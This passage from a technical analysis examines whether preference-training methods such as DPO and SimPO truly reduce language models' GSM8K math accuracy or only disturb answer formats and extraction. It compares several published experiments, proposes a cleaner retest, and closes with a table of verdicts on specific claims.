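A model that solves 73% of these problems in one test can still solve more than half of them. If Lu and colleagues' scores are close to the true accuracy, the leaderboard test marked as correct about 92% of the original model's right answers but only 70% of the SimPO model's. That calculation is rough, because the number of examples may have changed the models' reasoning as well as their answer format, and Lu and colleagues don't say whether they used the chat template. But three more worked examples are unlikely to raise accuracy by 22 points if the model had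 lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

The remaining 2.1-point drop amounts to 28 questions. If 12% of the answers changed, as in the earlier HumanEval example, the 95% interval would run from about −4.0 to −0.3 points. A small real loss is plausible, but the result could also be chance if a different share of answers changed.

The DPO model with the 18.9-point fall did not get the same retest. Lu and colleagues trained their own DPO version of Llama-3-Instruct, which scored 75.59%, half a point above the original. This does not necessarily contradict the SimPO paper's result, because the two training runs were very different. Lu and colleagues' run barely changed the model's chat replies, and such training can easily leave math accuracy unchanged. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies to 805 chat prompts with reference replies, their DPO raised the length-corrected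 win rate from 22.9% to 23.2%, while the SimPO team's DPO raised it from 26.0% to 40.3%.

The choice of preference data is a likely reason for this difference. Lu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback's original replies, which came from other models. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports an average win rate of 28.2% over five runs of DPO on Llama-3-Instruct with such data, and 44.2% when replies written by Llama itself were added. Two papers can therefore both report "DPO on Llama-3-Instruct" when one used a mild treatment and the other a strong one.

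Lu and colleagues' own SimPO run is more informative. It raised the chat win rate from 22.9% to 31.3% and left the GSM8K score unchanged at 75.06%. Their repeated version of SamPO raised the win rate to 35.1% and the GSM8K score to 77.8%. This model can therefore make clear gains in chat without losing accuracy on GSM8K.

### A zero-shot test of the second release

The SimPO team later made a second version (v0.2) of its Llama models, using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the preferred and rejected replies. After the models' release, users complained that they did worse on tests of specific abilities, including GSM8K. To investigate, the team trained Llama-3-Instruct with several learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights.

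For this test it used WildEval's *ZeroEval*, software for testing instruction-tuned models without showing them solved examples. By default, the model can generate up to 4,096 tokens and always picks the most likely next token. It has to return its reasoning and answer in JSON.

| Model | Chat win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, learning rate 4e-7 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
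| SimPO, learning rate 5e-7 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate 1e-6 (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The released model's chat win rate matches that of v0.2. The model lost 21.1 points in this test, compared with 13.0 on the leaderboard test, where it fell from 68.69% to 55.65%. Removing the solved examples and the leaderboard's software made the loss larger, so neither the old stop rule nor the style of the five examples can fully explain the loss for this checkpoint.

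The doubled beginning-of-text token described earlier is also a poor explanation for the drop, because it would have lowered the "before" score and made the drop look smaller.

A failure to write valid JSON could still account for some of the drop. The MMLU scores give a rough idea of how much. On the leaderboard's version, which requires no written reply, v0.2 lost only 0.6 points, so its knowledge seems nearly intact. In ZeroEval it lost 6.8. Suppose that this whole loss came from answers the software couldn't read. The unreadable share would then be

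1 − 54.9 / 61.7 ≈ 11%

If the same share of GSM8K answers were unreadable, the score would fall from 78.5% to 69.8%. That would explain 8.7 of the 21.1 points and leave 12.4, close to the leaderboard's 13.0. The agreement may be a coincidence. JSON errors could be more common in math replies, which contain more symbols and steps, and the MMLU loss could come from worse reasoning. The extraction rate for each model would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the paper doesn't give it.

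Lowering the learning rate to 5e-7 preserved about two-thirds of the gain in chat win rate and limited the GSM8K loss to 1.5 points. The team describes the higher rate's effect as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. A higher rate also changes a model's writing style more, so the experiment shows that the higher rate caused the lower score but not what went wrong in the replies.

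The model trained at 5e-7 has almost the same chat win rate as v0.1, 44.6% against 44.7%. Its GSM8K accuracy fell 1.5 points in ZeroEval, and v0.1's fell 2.1 points in Lu and colleagues' test. Results from two quite different protocols suggest that a chat improvement of that size lowers GSM8K accuracy only slightly, if at all.

### Gemma's unchanged score

*gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* (Meng, Xia and Chen) reports scores that look like a counterexample. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it scored 87.4% on GSM8K before further training, 88.5% after DPO and 88.0% after SimPO. Its chat win rate rose from 51.1% to 67.8% after DPO and 72.4% after SimPO. The GSM8K gains are 15 and 8 questions, small enough to be chance.

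Comparing these numbers with Llama's 18.9-point fall proves very little. The starting model and the replies it trained on are different. The Gemma data also used ArmoRM instead of PairRM, and the scores come from ZeroEval instead of the leaderboard test. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

The zero-shot retest of Llama allows a fairer comparison with Gemma, because both were tested with ZeroEval. At a learning rate of 1e-6, SimPO left Gemma's score at 87.4%, while Llama v0.2 lost 21.1 points. Both models had written their own training replies to UltraFeedback prompts, and ArmoRM had ranked both sets. The reward model, learning rate and test software therefore can't explain why only Llama's score fell sharply. *SimPO* suggests an underlying difference between the two model families but doesn't identify it.

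The Gemma result also shows that a model can change its solutions without losing accuracy. Meng and colleagues report that the average GSM8K reply was 14% shorter after SimPO. SimPO also made little difference to Gemma's math scores in the earlier comparison from *Tülu 3*.

### One large loss among many small gains

Lu and colleagues also trained Tulu2-13B from an SFT checkpoint, which is closer to the usual RLHF sequence than further training of a finished chat model. The checkpoint scored 40.56% on GSM8K. They tested 18 preference-trained versions under the same eight-example protocol, and 17 scored higher, by up to three points. IPO raised the score by 1.6 points, whereas it lowered Llama-3-Base's score by 24 points in the SimPO team's experiments.

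The exception was SimPO, which lowered the score to 29.57%, or 145 fewer correct answers. DPO raised the score to 43.44% at the same learning rate, so the learning rate alone can't explain the drop. But the SimPO version scored higher than the original on MMLU, and its score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, rose from 37.2% to 47.2%.

The IFEval gain makes a general failure to follow instructions less likely, but the GSM8K scores come from one strict extractor. The model might have followed written instructions better but been less likely to copy a format shown only in the examples. It might also have skipped steps in its working. Its replies to chat prompts grew from an average of 262 tokens to 336, but its solutions to math problems may not have grown longer.

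The choice of preference pairs can also lower GSM8K accuracy. Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred reply was always longer and one in which it was always shorter.

| DPO training pairs for Tulu2-13B | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.56% | 37.17% |
| Preferred reply longer | 41.24% | 37.89% |
| Preferred reply shorter | 34.50% | 6.00% |
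| All pairs | 42.61% | 43.76% |

Training on the short preferred replies lowered GSM8K accuracy by six points and left the model almost unable to follow exact instructions. Lu and colleagues attribute this to DPO's sums over tokens, described earlier, which undervalue a short preferred reply. SamPO instead compares the same number of tokens from both replies. A model trained with it on the same pairs scored 41.70% on GSM8K and 33.93% on IFEval. The drops therefore depended on how the training method used the pairs, and can't be explained by their subject matter alone.

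Human graders avoid most of the problems with extractors. Lu and colleagues had 30 annotators judge whether replies were acceptable or incorrect. The models were an SFT model based on Qwen1.5-72B and two versions trained further on about 480,000 preference pairs, one with DPO and one with SamPO. On hard logic and math questions, the share of acceptable replies rose from 69.5% to 73.3% with DPO and to 83.6% with SamPO. The test had between 500 and 1,000 questions, so the DPO gain could be chance, but SamPO's 14-point gain is too large for that. Although the category mixes logic with math and the preference data may have included similar problems, the result is useful evidence that preference training can improve reasoning as judged by human readers.

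### Does a supervised loss protect mathematics?

The SimPO paper's main alternative to a formatting explanation is a real loss of math ability that supervised training can prevent. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected replies, which the model can do while making both less likely.

Suppose the log probability of a correct solution falls from −20 to −25, and that of a wrong one falls from −22 to −40. The terms in DPO's margin are then

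β × (−25 + 20) − β × (−40 + 22) = 13β

The wider margin lowers the training loss, even though the correct solution is now e⁵, or about 148, times less likely than before. *SimPO* cites earlier research that found this problem with math pairs that differ by a single token, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". Because the two replies share most of their text, making the wrong one less likely can also make the right one less likely.

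A supervised loss adds a reward for keeping the preferred reply likely:

extra term in the loss = −λ × log p(preferred reply)

The constant λ sets the strength of this term. If the correct solution becomes 148 times less likely, the term rises by 5λ and penalizes the change.

The GSM8K results fit this explanation well for Llama and badly for Mistral. The table gives the average change across the five methods without the term and the four with it:

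| Starting model | Without supervised loss | With supervised loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | −2.6 | +0.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3-Base | −12.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, v0.1 | −16.8 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, v0.2 | −11.5 | −3.3 |

Some methods don't fit the averages. RRHF fell to 4.78% on Mistral-Base even though it includes the supervised term, which looks more like broken output than ordinary forgetting. In the v0.2 experiments, RRHF lost 10.0 points with the term, while KTO lost only 2.3 without it. The nine methods also differ in many other ways, so the grouping alone can't establish that the term caused the difference.

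In the team's one controlled comparison, adding the supervised loss to SimPO v0.2 raised its GSM8K score from 55.65% to 64.06%, recovering 8.4 of the 13.0 lost points, but lowered its chat win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. The supervised loss clearly affects the GSM8K score, but the lower win rate suggests that it may work by keeping the model closer to where it started. A lower learning rate also does this. The version trained at 5e-7 had a chat win rate of 44.6%, compared with 41.4% for the version with the supervised loss, and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K, though that drop was measured under the other protocol.

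Another possibility is that the term only preserves the answer format. Llama itself wrote the preferred replies in the v0.2 experiments, so imitating them teaches it little new mathematics. It mainly keeps the model's usual replies likely, including the way it lays out its working and states the answer. With a strict extractor, this would raise the score even if the arithmetic of the two versions were identical. The higher score could therefore reflect preserved reasoning, preserved formatting, or both.

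Lu and colleagues' results don't separate these possibilities. Llama-3-Instruct scored 75.59% on GSM8K after DPO, both with and without the supervised loss. Their DPO hadn't lowered the score, so there was no drop for the supervised loss to prevent.

ORPO's rise from 28.13% to 42.15% on Mistral-Base is weaker evidence for the term than it appears. UltraFeedback's preferred replies include some from much stronger models, such as GPT-4, so imitating them is ordinary SFT on better examples. It is also unclear which model the ORPO run started from. The paper says its ORPO runs started from the same SFT checkpoints as the other methods. But the team lists `mistral-orpo-beta`, from ORPO's own developers, as the model for this result, and the team's *SimPO* collection on Hugging Face contains no ORPO version of its Mistral SFT model. The ORPO model also scored 3.1 points higher on MMLU than the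 SFT model, which would be a surprising gain from preference training. If the ORPO model came from a different starting model, the 14-point difference isn't a before-and-after result.

### The test that would decide it

The most useful missing result is a GSM8K score for the DPO, R-DPO and CPO versions of Llama-3-Instruct, tested with their chat template, no solved examples, and answers in ordinary text. ZeroEval comes close to this test for SimPO v0.2, but it requires answers in JSON, which adds a new format problem, and the SimPO team didn't report ZeroEval scores for the other Llama methods.

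The Hugging Face collection makes the test easy to run. It contains nine versions of Llama-3-Instruct from each release, 18 in all. Together with Meta's original model, they would need to write about 25,000 replies to the GSM8K questions under each protocol. Three protocols should be enough for a first answer:

- the leaderboard's five-example prompt, exactly as before
- the same prompt with no stop rule, cutting the replies afterward
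- the question alone in the chat template, with a request to reason and finish with "Answer:" and a number

The tester should start every prompt with exactly one beginning-of-text token, save the replies, and score them with both the strict extractor and a tolerant one that accepts a clearly stated answer anywhere in the reply. If the DPO model's deficit disappears in the second protocol, the stop rule caused it. If it disappears only in the third, the more likely cause is the prompt or the missing template. If it stays near 19 points in all three protocols with the tolerant extractor, DPO damaged the model's ability to solve these problems in writing.

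The next step would be to read the questions that the original model solved and the DPO model missed. Doing the same for CPO, which has the supervised loss, would show whether its advantage lies in the calculations or in the last line. A cleaner test of the supervised loss would be to retrain SimPO with and without it, because the collection doesn't include the version that the team trained with that loss. Matching the two versions' chat win rates would also help avoid mistaking the effect of weaker training for the effect of the loss.

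### Verdicts on preference training

In the table, a claim survives if the evidence still supports it after the available checks, fails if a better-controlled result contradicts it, and is undecided if either format or ability could explain the score. The benchmarks used in the SimPO paper and by Lu and colleagues don't include a programming test scored by running code, so the verdict on code is based on the earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues.

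| Claim | Controls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DPO lowered Llama-3-Instruct's leaderboard GSM8K score by 18.9 points | Same protocol for both models, and a fall far too large for chance | Survives |
| That fall was a loss of mathematical ability | One protocol, with no second extractor | Undecided |
| SimPO v0.1 cost Llama-3-Instruct 18 points of ability | The same weights lost 2.1 points under another protocol | Fails |
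| SimPO v0.2 damaged Llama-3-Instruct's mathematics | Large losses under two protocols and almost none at lower learning rates, but no count of JSON failures | Undecided, though some real loss is likely |
| SimPO damaged Tulu2-13B's mathematics | SFT starting point and same protocol, but one strict extractor | Undecided |
| Preference training always lowers GSM8K accuracy | No clear loss for Gemma, for Tulu2-13B after DPO, or for Llama after milder training | Fails |
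| A supervised loss raises SimPO's GSM8K score | SimPO v0.2 with and without the term, same protocol | Survives for Llama-3-Instruct |
| A supervised loss protects mathematical reasoning | Same comparison, with no check of the answer format | Undecided |
| ORPO raised Mistral-Base's accuracy by 14 points | Starting checkpoint in doubt | Undecided |
| Chat RLHF seriously harms programming in large models | Bai and colleagues' 52B code model before and after RLHF, with ten sampling settings | Fails for that model |
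| Post-training greatly reduced GPT-4's accuracy in multiple-choice mathematics | OpenAI's test of both checkpoints with worked examples, 233 questions | Fails, but a loss of a few points is possible |
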